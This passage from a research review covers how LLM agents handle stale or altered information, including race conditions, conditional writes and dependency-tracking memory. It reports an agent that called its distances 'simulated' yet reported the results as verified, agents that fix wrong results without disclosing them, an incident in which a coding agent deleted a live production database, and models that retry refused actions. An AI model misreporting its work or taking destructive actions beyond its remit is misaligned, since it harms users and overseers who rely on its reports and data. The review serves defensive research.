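In STALE, the model has to work out that something has changed. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, but models still made errors. They gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. In one version, the current statement appeared with three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement took the place of one of the unrelated ones, and everything else stayed the same.

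Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the outdated statement was absent. When it was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors repeated the outdated value. In a related test with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers let the search return about 34 statements instead of four. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the current statement was always among those returned.

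The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the newer statements are invented and the older ones often match the real world. For example, an earlier statement in the test correctly gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one gives Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training rather than on the old record. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

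*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) avoids this problem by using facts that no model could have learned beforehand. A text might say that a meeting is on Thursday, then correct this to Monday. The test compares how likely the model is to continue with "Thursday" after this text and after one in which Thursday is the day of some other event. The old value kept some influence on every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which became less likely to give it. That same model fell to 44.6% in the other experiment, so familiar facts may explain much of that fall.

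The same work suggests why a correction might not fully remove an old value. In six models, preventing the answer from drawing directly on the old statement made no difference, because the old value still reached the answer through the text that followed it, including the correction itself. Removing a stale record before the model reads the context window should therefore be more reliable than keeping it with a note that it is wrong, at least for these models.

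The position of an old value can matter even when the text clearly marks it as obsolete. In *When Context Changes* (2026), moving the old value closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B give it as the answer 6.1 percentage points more often. Llama-3.1-8B was much more robust and answered 697 of 720 questions correctly across all versions of the test. Developers therefore can't assume that an order that suits one model will suit another.

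### Recovering from a wrong tool result

The experiments so far give the model one chance to answer. A working agent can make more tool calls and may find evidence that an earlier result was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of altered result.

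The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recovered 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of alteration, and Llama-3.3-70B 71 to 78%. These rates give some support to the view that capable models can sort good evidence from bad, but in 54.8% of the runs, or nearly two thirds of the recoveries, the agent got the right answer without mentioning that the earlier result was wrong. The agents often noticed when a result was missing or clearly irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong.

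Silent recovery doesn't harm the answer, but it could harm the next task. If the harness saves the trace to a memory store, it saves the wrong result without a correction. The experiment didn't test this. It also used results that were never true, whereas a stale record once was. Some of the models may also have known the answers from training.

How well an agent recovers from a misleading tool result depends heavily on what it sees next. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found with Qwen2.5-7B that later correct results made up for much of the damage from an early misleading one. When the tool kept returning plausible but wrong evidence, the model could do worse than with no evidence. Even a correct result doesn't guarantee recovery. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, describes one that called the tool again and got the right value, then replaced it with a wrong one while reasoning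 about the answer.

In longer tasks, an agent can read a warning correctly and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which an error had led to a visible failure. In 72% of them (68 runs), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These were all failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch their errors in time.

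### Which findings may not hold for current models

None of the four main studies tested a model as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The results for small models are the least likely to apply to newer models. Qwen3-14B made far fewer errors than Qwen2.5-7B when an outdated statement was present, and GPT-4.1 recovered from altered tool results much more often than Llama-3.3-70B. A current leading model would probably handle two clearly dated statements almost perfectly. The overall STALE scores are probably out of date too, although the difference between Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4 shows that two leading models of the same period can perform very differently.

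The effect of a misleading date is harder to predict. It grew with model size, so greater ability alone may not remove it. But the largest model in that experiment had only 8 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might notice that a note conflicts with a live calendar and check which is right. Two of the other weaknesses have appeared in newer models. GPT-5.5 missed most of the outdated assumptions that were left unstated in Sun and He's tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 often accepted false assumptions in a question.

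Newer models also struggle in *CLASHarness* (2026), a related but harder test in which agents operate a computer while other agents give them false information. To pass, an agent must doubt the claim, check it on screen, correct the error and hand over the work properly. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8% of the individual checks but completed only 28.7% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only 1.7 points higher with high reasoning effort than with low. The tasks also require many steps of computer work, so the low completion rates can't be attributed to poor judgement alone.

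*The Memory Trap* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how a recent model uses saved records. In one session, the user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to prioritise speed "here". The researchers later gave the model other tasks, with either the transcript of that session or its own note about the session. With the transcript, the model took unsafe actions about as often as with no memory. With the note, the rate rose in all four comparisons, in one case from 7% to 29%. Only 22% of the model's notes recorded that the priority applied to the original task.

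## Checking again at the moment of action

The second remedy lets an agent plan with old results but requires a fresh reading before it acts. The shop's agent could use the morning count to decide that the hotel's order is worth pursuing and to draft a quote, then call the stock tool again before sending it. Planning with an outdated count wastes some work, but acting on one may leave the shop owing the hotel kettles that it doesn't have.

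The main advantage of checking again over labelling records is that it works even when nothing in the context window shows that a record is out of date. In that situation, Hu and Ramachandran's models nearly always acted on the stale value. A new tool call supplies the current value even if the summary left out details about the old one or the model misjudges its age. The agent that published a library after its signing key became invalid would also have avoided the mistake by running the verification again.

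### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a record has probability p of failing the decision at hand, that a failure would cost L, and that a check costs c. Acting without a check then costs p × L on average. If the check is accurate and always prevents the loss, acting after a check costs only c. The agent should therefore check when

p × L > c

In this invented example, each check costs the shop £1. If there is a 1% chance that the kettle has sold out but is still on the website, and an order the shop can't fill costs it £20, the expected loss is 0.01 × £20 = £0.20, so the check isn't worth £1. If there is a 40% chance that the stock no longer covers the hotel's order, and a broken promise costs £500, the expected loss is 0.4 × £500 = £200, so the agent should check.

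The weak point is p, because someone has to estimate it, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were poor at such judgements. But the rule can also be written as p > c/L, which shows how accurate the estimate has to be. For the hotel, c/L is 1/500, so a check is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is below 0.2%. With a four-hour-old count, the chance is clearly higher than that, even without a good estimate. For the website, the threshold is 5%, and the estimate matters more. A developer can therefore require a check before every action whose failure would be expensive and leave the rest to the model's judgement.

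Many checks, like a web search, take little time or computing power, but some, like verifying a whole software library again, take a lot. Some researchers therefore prefer to save the results of earlier checks and track what those results depend on.

A check doesn't always prevent the loss, because something may change after it or the agent may check the wrong fact. If checking prevents only a share r of the losses, the agent should check when r × p × L > c.

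### Why one expiry time does not suit every decision

Giving each cached tool result an expiry time is a rougher version of the same idea. The cloud provider AWS, in *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, recommends setting this time according to how quickly the data changes, with minutes for weather and hours or days for reference material. Long expiry times produce stale results, and short ones leave little to reuse. AWS therefore also recommends deleting a cached result as soon as its source changes, which only works if the source sends a notification when it changes.

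*Tool Cache Agent*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, has a language model set the expiry time for each tool. The model also identifies which actions make which cached results wrong, so that when an agent deletes an order, the cache drops its copy of that order. This made agents up to 1.69 times as fast without reducing their accuracy, although the speed gain was at most 6% on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The deletion rules respond to the agent's own tool calls, so a customer buying a kettle on the website wouldn't trigger one.

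The larger difficulty is that an expiry time belongs to a tool or a type of data, while the time for which a result is good enough depends on the decision. With 142 kettles at 09:00 and 20 sales an hour, the count supports a decision that needs q kettles for

(142 − q) / 20 hours

That is about seven hours for keeping the kettle on the website, 2.1 hours for promising 100 kettles, and six minutes for promising 140. A one-hour expiry time would make the agent repeat the website check several times, but would still let it promise 140 kettles that the shop no longer has. To avoid both errors, the harness would need a maximum age for each kind of action.

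### The check-to-use gap

Even a newly read fact can change before an agent acts on it. The interval between reading a fact and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied Unix programs that check a file and then act on it, assuming it is still the same file. In one example, a mail program confirms that a mailbox is an ordinary file and then adds a letter to it. If someone replaces the mailbox between the two steps, the letter ends up somewhere else.

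According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if the program leaves a gap between the check and the action, and someone untrusted can change the relevant facts in between. They also explain that Unix looks up a file name each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to a different file the second time. A file descriptor, the reference a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to that file. A program that uses the descriptor for both the check and the action can't end up with a different file, although the contents may still change.

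Ordinary purchases can make the shop agent's stock figure out of date, even without an attacker. The gap between checking and acting is also longer than in most programs, since a language model can take several seconds to choose its next action. If the shop's 20 kettle sales an hour come at random times, there is about a 5% chance of at least one sale during a ten-second gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo, an existing set of tasks with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools, and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of these, they found that one call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. A change between the two calls could therefore cause an error, but the count doesn't measure how often this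 happened.

The researchers tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of plans with such a gap only from 55 to 53. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor that watched for those pairs caught 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third combined a risky pair into a single tool, which shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. A combined tool doesn't wait for the model to read the first result, so it is suitable only when a program can decide whether to continue.

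With all three defences, the share of affected runs fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five on 66 tasks. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 plans that Lilienthal and Hong had labelled as vulnerable. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 plans would detect about eight, so the 12% may count only the runs that the monitor detected. The shorter gap is much better evidence than the fall in affected runs.

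### Web pages that change while an agent thinks

Browser agents, which operate websites through clicks and typing, have the same problem within a single step. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button while the agent was choosing an action. Others changed a value, for example by raising a ticket's price from $500 to $700 when the agent had been told to pay at most $600. A third group contained something that expired, such as a one-time password.

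Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three failed in the nine cases with changing values or expiring steps, but coped with the five in which the layout changed. The seven clicked at a position on the screen, which might now hold an advertisement. The other three selected a specific element of the page, so their click still reached the right button after it moved. Selecting an element is like using a file descriptor instead of a file name, and it has the same limit. The agent reaches the right object but doesn't check whether a value has changed, so it can press the intended button and still pay $700.

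The defence records changes to the page from the moment the agent observes it. Immediately before the agent acts, a program checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this defence to one of the agents that had failed in every case, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the error in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no difference, presumably because the model still based its action on the old page.

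The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. For the kettles, the shorter gap would reduce the chance of a sale during it from about 5% to less than 0.1%. The researchers also timed page changes to fall within the remaining gap, and only five of 2,000 attempts succeeded.

These results show that the defence blocks wrong actions, but not how much useful work it also blocks. An agent that never clicked anything would also have made no errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, can stop the agent, but they don't measure how often this happens. It could happen most of the time on a busy news site.

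### Making the check part of the action

The remaining gap disappears only if checking and acting are one operation. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent submit an action together with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition holds. Browsers don't yet offer this, but databases do, usually as a conditional write.

Suppose the hotel had phoned at 10:00, when the shop still had 122 kettles.

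1. The agent reads the kettle's record. The database returns a stock of 122 and the record's version number, 7.
2. While the model is preparing the order, a customer buys one kettle. The database changes the stock to 121 and the version to 8.
3. The agent asks the database to reserve 100 kettles only if the record is still at version 7.
4. The database compares the two numbers and refuses, because the record is now at version 8. Had it still been at version 7, the database would have reserved the kettles and raised the version to 8 in the same operation, so no other change could have slipped in between.
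5. The agent reads the record again and decides whether to retry.

*S-Bus* (2026) notes that HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites, has included such a condition since 1999.

How the agent phrases the write also affects whether other changes survive. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes writes that set a value regardless of what was there before from writes that build on the earlier value. If the agent worked out that 22 kettles would remain and set the stock to 22, it would erase the customer's purchase, whereas telling the database to subtract 100 would preserve it.

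The refusal in the example was unnecessary, since 121 kettles are enough for an order of 100. The agent could instead have asked the database to reserve 100 kettles only if at least 100 were in stock. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of condition with several alternatives, using 16 operations on a real database, such as restarting a job or giving someone access. One operation approves a data set for general use. A routine audit entry changes the version of the data set's record but not its quality, whereas a failed quality test changes both. The researchers made a harmful change during the gap in some trials and a harmless one in others.

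| Rule before writing | Unsafe writes (% of trials) | Writes blocked after a harmless change (%) | Completed safely (% of trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Separate fresh reading, then write | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Write only if nothing in the database has changed | 0 | 100 | 29.0 |
| Write only if the record's version is the same | 0 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Write only if the stated conditions still hold | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |
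| Lock the record, then check and write | 0 | 0 | 89.8 |

This test placed each change exactly where a separate fresh reading would miss it. The reading therefore let every harmful change through, as did having no check, so r in the rule above was zero. In another test, up to 16 programs changed records at random times. Unsafe writes reached 66.0% without a check in one of the busiest settings, but never exceeded 0.2% with a separate fresh reading. A separate reading always leaves a gap before the action, but a short gap rarely matters unless the timing of changes is deliberate or the number of actions is very large.

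The reading worked so well in the second test because a program compared the values and wrote within about a millisecond. If a language model took ten seconds to process the new result, much of the gap between reading and writing would return. For actions with a clear requirement, such as a minimum stock level, the model should probably set the condition beforehand and leave the final comparison to software.

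### Choosing the condition

Specific conditions protect only against problems that someone has thought of, although the table seems to favour them over version numbers. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval or an exhausted shared quota. The specific conditions stopped none of them. The version check stopped three, because those changes altered the record the agent was about to update. In the shop, a condition that requires 100 kettles in stock would still allow the order after a colleague had added a safety recall to the record. A version check would stop the order, but it would also do so whenever a customer bought a single kettle.

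Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. One hazard was that an agent might delete a file just as another program started to depend on it. Requiring that no other program depend on the file prevented the deletion if the other program had already registered its dependency. But when the two operations overlapped, the agent still deleted the file in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared only when the agent and the other program both had to lock the same record before starting.

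It also matters whether the model or the harness supplies the version number. When the check compared the database's version with the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed when it should have failed. Under the same conditions, there were no unsafe writes when the harness stored the version itself. Larger models usually copied the number correctly, but there is little reason to ask a model to do this.

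An agent also needs to respond sensibly when an action is refused. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that were no longer safe and measured how often four small models tried them again. When the refusal message mentioned only a new version and came with an outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. With current data, the rate fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition. The database would have refused these attempts too, but each one wastes time, and an agent that keeps trying may look for another way to carry out the action.

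The comparison usually takes less than a millisecond. The larger loss is the model's work on an action that the database then refuses. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends that agents lock a record before they read it if wasted reasoning is the greater loss. An agent that can't get the lock then doesn't start the work. However, a lock makes everyone else wait. If the shop's agent locked the kettle's record while it negotiated with the hotel, no customer could buy a kettle until it finished.

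### Checking everything the agent has read

A write can depend on more than the record it changes. An agent that edits one file of a program may rely on what it read in five others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM for teams of agents that work on the same code. It gives each file a version number and remembers the version that each agent last read. Before agent i writes, STORM tests

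v_g^obs = v_g^cur for every file g in S_i

where S_i is the set of files the agent has read, v_g^obs is the version it saw, and v_g^cur is the current version. If any file has changed, STORM refuses the write, returns the current text of the target file and lists the other files that are out of date.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with the common practice of giving each agent a separate copy of the code and merging the copies at the end. Agents had to complete software libraries so that the code passed each library's automatic tests. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams passed an average of 82.5% of the tests per library with STORM and 63.8% with separate copies. STORM also did better with the other two models. But agents that used STORM could see each other's progress and leave explanatory comments in the code, so the version check may not account for the whole difference.

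STORM compares less favourably with a single agent. One agent working alone averaged 66.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with the other two models it did slightly better than the STORM team on this measure. STORM still passed more tests in total with all three models, because it helped most with large libraries. Teams also cost more. Refusing a write after any change to any file has the same drawback as the version check in the database tests, because even a corrected typo in a comment counts as a change.

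### A fresh reading of the wrong database

All of these methods test whether something has changed, but a developer reported an accident in July 2026 that had a different cause. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had access to a personal website's live database and was repairing its structure with a tool called Prisma. One of Prisma's commands needs a second, disposable database to work in. The agent gave it the address of the live one, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

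Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, adds that the losses included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the database from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables. The agent stopped, told the developer that the database was gone and accepted the blame. Most of the content could be recovered from backups and other sources.

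The agent had the right address for the live database and used it where a disposable one belonged. Neither account suggests that the address or the agent's data was out of date. Reading the tables again would have confirmed that the database was there and working. The useful check would have been whether the tool could safely erase that database.

Will Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma's open-source software, blames the tools more than the agents. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), he explains that Prisma erases the disposable database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma's new version doesn't need a disposable database. It also applies the idea of a conditional write to a whole database. It stores a version marker in each database, records the starting version in every planned change to the structure, and rejects the change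 if the two don't match.

Madden says that this also protects against a wrong address, but it does so only if the live and test databases are at different versions. If they are at the same version, as they may well be just after an update, both meet the condition and the change goes ahead in the wrong database. To prevent this, each database would also need a label for its role, and the tool would have to compare that label with the role the developer intended.

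A fresh reading also doesn't help with several of the earlier failures. Rereading the notebook in which the researcher tried twenty outcomes would return the same p = 0.03. Before buying the earbuds with another user's saved card, the agent could have checked the card and found it still valid. An agent can confirm that an approval is still on file without learning whether the user meant it to cover a new task.

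## Recording what each result rests on

Some checks take too much work to repeat before every action. Verifying a software library may involve a security scan, a signature check and a compliance review, and an agent that repeats all of them every time gains little from having a memory. An expiry time doesn't suit the verdict, because it could stay good for years or become worthless within the hour, depending on whether someone revokes the signing key.

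A more precise method is to save each verdict with links to the premises it depends on, and to withdraw the verdict when one of those premises fails. The agent can then repeat only the checks affected by the failure and reuse every other verdict.

### Truth maintenance systems

The idea goes back to the truth maintenance system Jon Doyle published in 1979. It recorded the reasons for each belief, so that when a premise failed, the program could find and retract whatever depended on it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes such a program as a problem solver that draws conclusions and a truth maintenance system that records how the solver reached them. This record serves as a cache, so the solver never has to draw the same conclusion twice.

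One of de Kleer's examples has three unknowns, each either 0 or 1. Testing a value requires a huge calculation, the factorial of 100,000 or 100,001. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the latest choice whenever it reaches a contradiction, takes 14. Keeping a record of earlier results reduces the number to six, one for each value of each unknown.

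In a system like Doyle's, a program either accepts a statement or doesn't, and all the statements it accepts at one time must be consistent. De Kleer instead labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label for the verdict on the library would include a set such as {the key is valid, the model is sound, the library's own code is sound}. If the program could also reach that verdict from other assumptions, the label would include a second set, and the verdict would hold as long as every assumption in at least one set did.

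*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agent memory. After a change, the saved items that need revision are

S_t = Desc*(C_t ∪ D_{t−1}) ∩ V_artifact

C_t contains the sources that have changed, and D_{t−1} contains the checks that failed earlier and remain unresolved. Desc* includes everything that depends on them, directly or through other items, and V_artifact limits this set to the agent's saved work. If the dependency records are complete, the agent can leave everything outside the resulting set alone.

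That condition was easier to meet in the older systems, because the problem solver supplied a formal reason with every conclusion. An agent usually learns about a dependency from a sentence in a pasted document, and it usually learns about a failure from a message about something else.

### A library, a model and a key

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that published a library after its signing key became invalid, built a memory system called Tether for this situation. They define what it means for an object to pass verification as

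pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ pass_t(u) for every u that v rests on

Here v is an exact version of an object, own_t(v) is true if nothing is wrong with that version itself at time t, and ∧ means "and". The definition is recursive, so checking whether the library passes requires applying the same rule to everything it depends on.

In their example, version 2 of a library called grouse uses version 3 of a model called aspen, which someone signed with version 4 of a key called onyx. After the revocation, the rule gives these results:

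| Object | Sound in itself? | Does everything it rests on pass? | Passes? | Steps from the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key onyx v4 | No | It rests on nothing | No | 0 |
| Model aspen v3 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Library grouse v2 | Yes | No | No | 2 |

A build log in session 1 mentions both links in the chain, the notice in session 23 mentions only the key, and the request in session 29 mentions only the library. No single message contains both the whole chain and the failure.

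### Why a better model is not enough

A short proof shows that a more capable model would not solve this problem by itself. Suppose the key is still valid in one world, and its owner has revoked it in another. The memory stores in the two worlds are identical except for what they record about the key.

1. The user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory system searches for records that resemble the request and finds the library's passing verdict, but nothing about the key.
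2. The context window is therefore the same in both worlds.
3. A model that starts from the same state and reads the same text makes the same decision, or chooses between decisions with the same probabilities.
4. Publishing is wrong in the world where the key has failed. Refusing is wrong in the world where it hasn't.

The model can be right in both worlds only by checking again, which the memory was meant to make unnecessary. The proof assumes that the memory system passes on each record exactly as stored. To avoid another check, something outside the window therefore has to change the verdict before the model reads it, or add the missing record about the key.

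### How Tether withdraws a verdict

Tether records the links when the agent verifies the library, because the build log that lists its components is usually in view then. The library usually isn't in view when the key fails weeks later, so Tether follows the recorded links when a request arrives.

1. After the session in which the library passes, a language model writes the verdict to the memory store, along with the exact versions it rests on.
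2. When the notice about the key arrives, the memory writer marks the key's own verdict as failed. It doesn't need to know that the library exists.
3. When the user asks for the library, an ordinary program follows the saved links through the whole store. If it reaches a failure, it shows the library's verdict to the agent as unsettled.
4. The agent no longer sees a passing verdict, so it runs the check, learns that the library fails and doesn't publish it.

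The program changes what the agent reads but not the stored verdict, and it searches the links again for each request. Because "unsettled" doesn't mean "failed", a mistaken link usually leads to one unnecessary check. The search takes about 0.07 milliseconds and needs no language model, although writing the links makes the memory writer use 21% more tokens.

Wang and colleagues also tried showing the agent the records that each verdict rests on, without withdrawing any verdicts. This saved some checks, but the agent published 2.6% of the objects with a failed premise, compared with 0.3% under the normal method. Permanently saving the withdrawn verdicts as unsettled also raised the rate above the normal method's, to 2.0%. The memory writer later read the altered values as if a session had stated them, and so left more failures unmarked.

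Tether also withdraws a verdict when the store contains a reference to a newer version of anything the verdict rests on. This is a precaution, since the older version may still be fine. In the main experiment, this precaution led Tether to withdraw 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. A fresh check doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the verdict.

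### What the Fallout benchmark found

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built Fallout, a program that generates long conversation histories in which a failure appears far from the objects it affects. The main data set has 60 histories about software, research data and manufacturing. A simulated user with no information about the experiment's purpose wrote the messages. Each failure came at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermined.

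Every memory system received the same histories. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then handled 720 requests, each to publish a few objects. Its instructions were to reuse what its memory established, check only the rest, and never publish a failing object. The plain fact memory in the table is Tether without the links and withdrawals.

| Memory | Objects with a failed premise that the agent published (%) | Checks per object |
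|---|---|---|
| Empty, so the agent checks everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, with all verdicts discarded after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects that rested on something that had failed. With Tether, it published four of them and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all earlier verdicts after any failure was just as safe but used 32% more checks than Tether. The benchmark probably makes this simpler method look better than it is, because the benchmark's failures occur late and close together. If failures kept occurring, an agent using this method would end up checking nearly everything.

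The results also fit the proof. Wang and colleagues examined cases where the agent saw an outdated passing verdict from the plain fact memory and decided without checking. The agent published 645 of 657 objects when the window held nothing about the failed premise, and still published 199 of 318 when the window mentioned it. A stronger model might avoid many of the errors in the second group, especially since the researchers had turned off GPT-6 Luna's reasoning, but it couldn't reliably avoid those in the first group without checking.

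Showing the whole plain fact store to both the memory writer and the agent removed the limit on the window, but the agent still published 25% of the objects that had a failed premise. In these tests, showing all the facts was much less effective than having a program follow the links.

Much of the safety of A-Mem and Graphiti came from the agent repeating its checks. A-Mem, which links saved notes on related subjects, put the failed premise in the agent's context window for over 99% of the affected objects, but the agent still checked most objects again. Graphiti marks a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, but "the key is revoked" doesn't contradict "the library passed". In a variant of the benchmark where the agent was told to rely on its memory, it published 37% of the objects with a failed premise when using A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

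The researchers estimate that Tether's extra text is worthwhile once a check uses the equivalent of about 5,400 tokens. A security scan may well use more than that. Looking up the number of kettles in Leeds probably uses fewer, so the shop's agent should look again.

### When the dependency arrives separately

In the main experiment, the user always stated the dependencies in the message that asked for the verification. In a real project, a developer might paste a list of components on Monday and ask for a security check on Thursday, or the other way round. Wang and colleagues tested this with 20 more histories, and Tether was much less safe on them.

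| When the user stated the dependencies | Dependencies recorded by Tether (%) | Published with Tether (%) | Published with plain facts (%) | Published with A-Mem (%) | Published with Graphiti (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100 | 0.6 | 57.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| In an earlier session | 84.0 | 9.4 | 58.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| In a later session | 65.8 | 22.1 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

All the publication rates are for objects with a failed premise. A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether once the dependencies arrived separately, but the agent checked more than nine in ten objects when using them. Discarding every verdict after a failure also remained safe, because that method doesn't require knowing the dependencies. It produced no failing publications among 451 objects with a failed premise.

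The limited window also causes problems when the system writes a record. If the user had stated a dependency earlier, the memory writer had to find that statement among the records retrieved for the current session. It recorded all 274 dependencies whose statements were in its window and none of the 52 whose statements weren't. If the user stated the dependency later, the writer had to add it to an old verdict. It often saved the new fact without updating the verdict, even when the verdict was in its window.

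The search itself worked well. The agent published one of 370 failing objects when Tether had recorded the whole chain between the object and the failure, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Giving Tether the correct dependencies reduced the overall share of failing objects published in this experiment from 9.1% to 0.2%.

Long chains are the most fragile, because one missing link is enough to hide a failure. If the writer misses each link with probability p, the chance that a chain of d links is incomplete is

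1 − (1 − p)^d

A writer that misses one link in ten would break about 27% of three-link chains. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the links from the main data set, the share of failing objects that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 10.5%.

The memory writer also has to detect the failure. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether's rate rose to 30%, even though the user stated the dependencies with the verdicts. About half of these errors involved a missing link, and the rest a failure that the writer never recorded. Qwen missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much better, with a rate of 0.6%.

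A test with 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language had a similar result. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to check the affected versions, the agent published none of the objects that depended on them. When the user pasted the advisory while asking for something else, the writer usually failed to mark the affected versions, and the agent published about two thirds of them. It still published none of the objects that depended on them, but only because Tether withdraws verdicts when a newer version exists. Without that precaution, it would have published 54% of those objects.

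Wang and colleagues accept that an agent with an incomplete list of dependencies should check everything if even one failing publication would be unacceptable. Tether would work much better with a build tool that lists every component automatically than with a chat in which people mention components now and then.

### When a conclusion has another reason

In Tether's definition, an object fails as soon as anything it depends on fails. That is right for a chain of signatures, but many everyday conclusions have more than one reason and may still hold when one of them fails.

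In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can tell when a retraction should change their answer. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if none had priority. After the model chose candidate B, the researchers withdrew B's priority and asked again. In half of the cases B also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

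All ten open-weight models answered every first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time on average when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A brief written explanation before the answer raised the lower figure to 74.5%. The models often seemed to treat the loss of one reason as a rejection of B. In Fallout, the agent made the opposite error and kept a verdict it should have doubted.

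A system can avoid both errors by marking the conclusion as unsettled and checking it again, but only if it has a way to check. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant concludes that a review at 3pm on Friday is feasible because the user is free that afternoon. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon and says nothing about the review. No tool can verify a conclusion such as "the review is feasible".

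StateGraph has to infer dependencies between records because nobody stated them. For each likely pair, it uses a language model to judge whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the dependency is strict. When the first record becomes invalid, StateGraph looks for other current evidence for the second and withdraws it only if there is none. If the second record only partly relied on the first, StateGraph marks it as uncertain.

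The test covered 40 cases in which a change had further consequences. StateGraph scored 79.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary withdrawals, compared with 64.3% for a version of CUPMem. Without the search for other evidence, the rate of unnecessary withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

These figures are preliminary. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, only ten had chains of three or more steps, and the records no longer show how many times each system ran. StateGraph scored only 61.7% on identifying the dependencies. The same language model proposes the dependencies, tests them and looks for other support, so it may repeat one misunderstanding at every stage.

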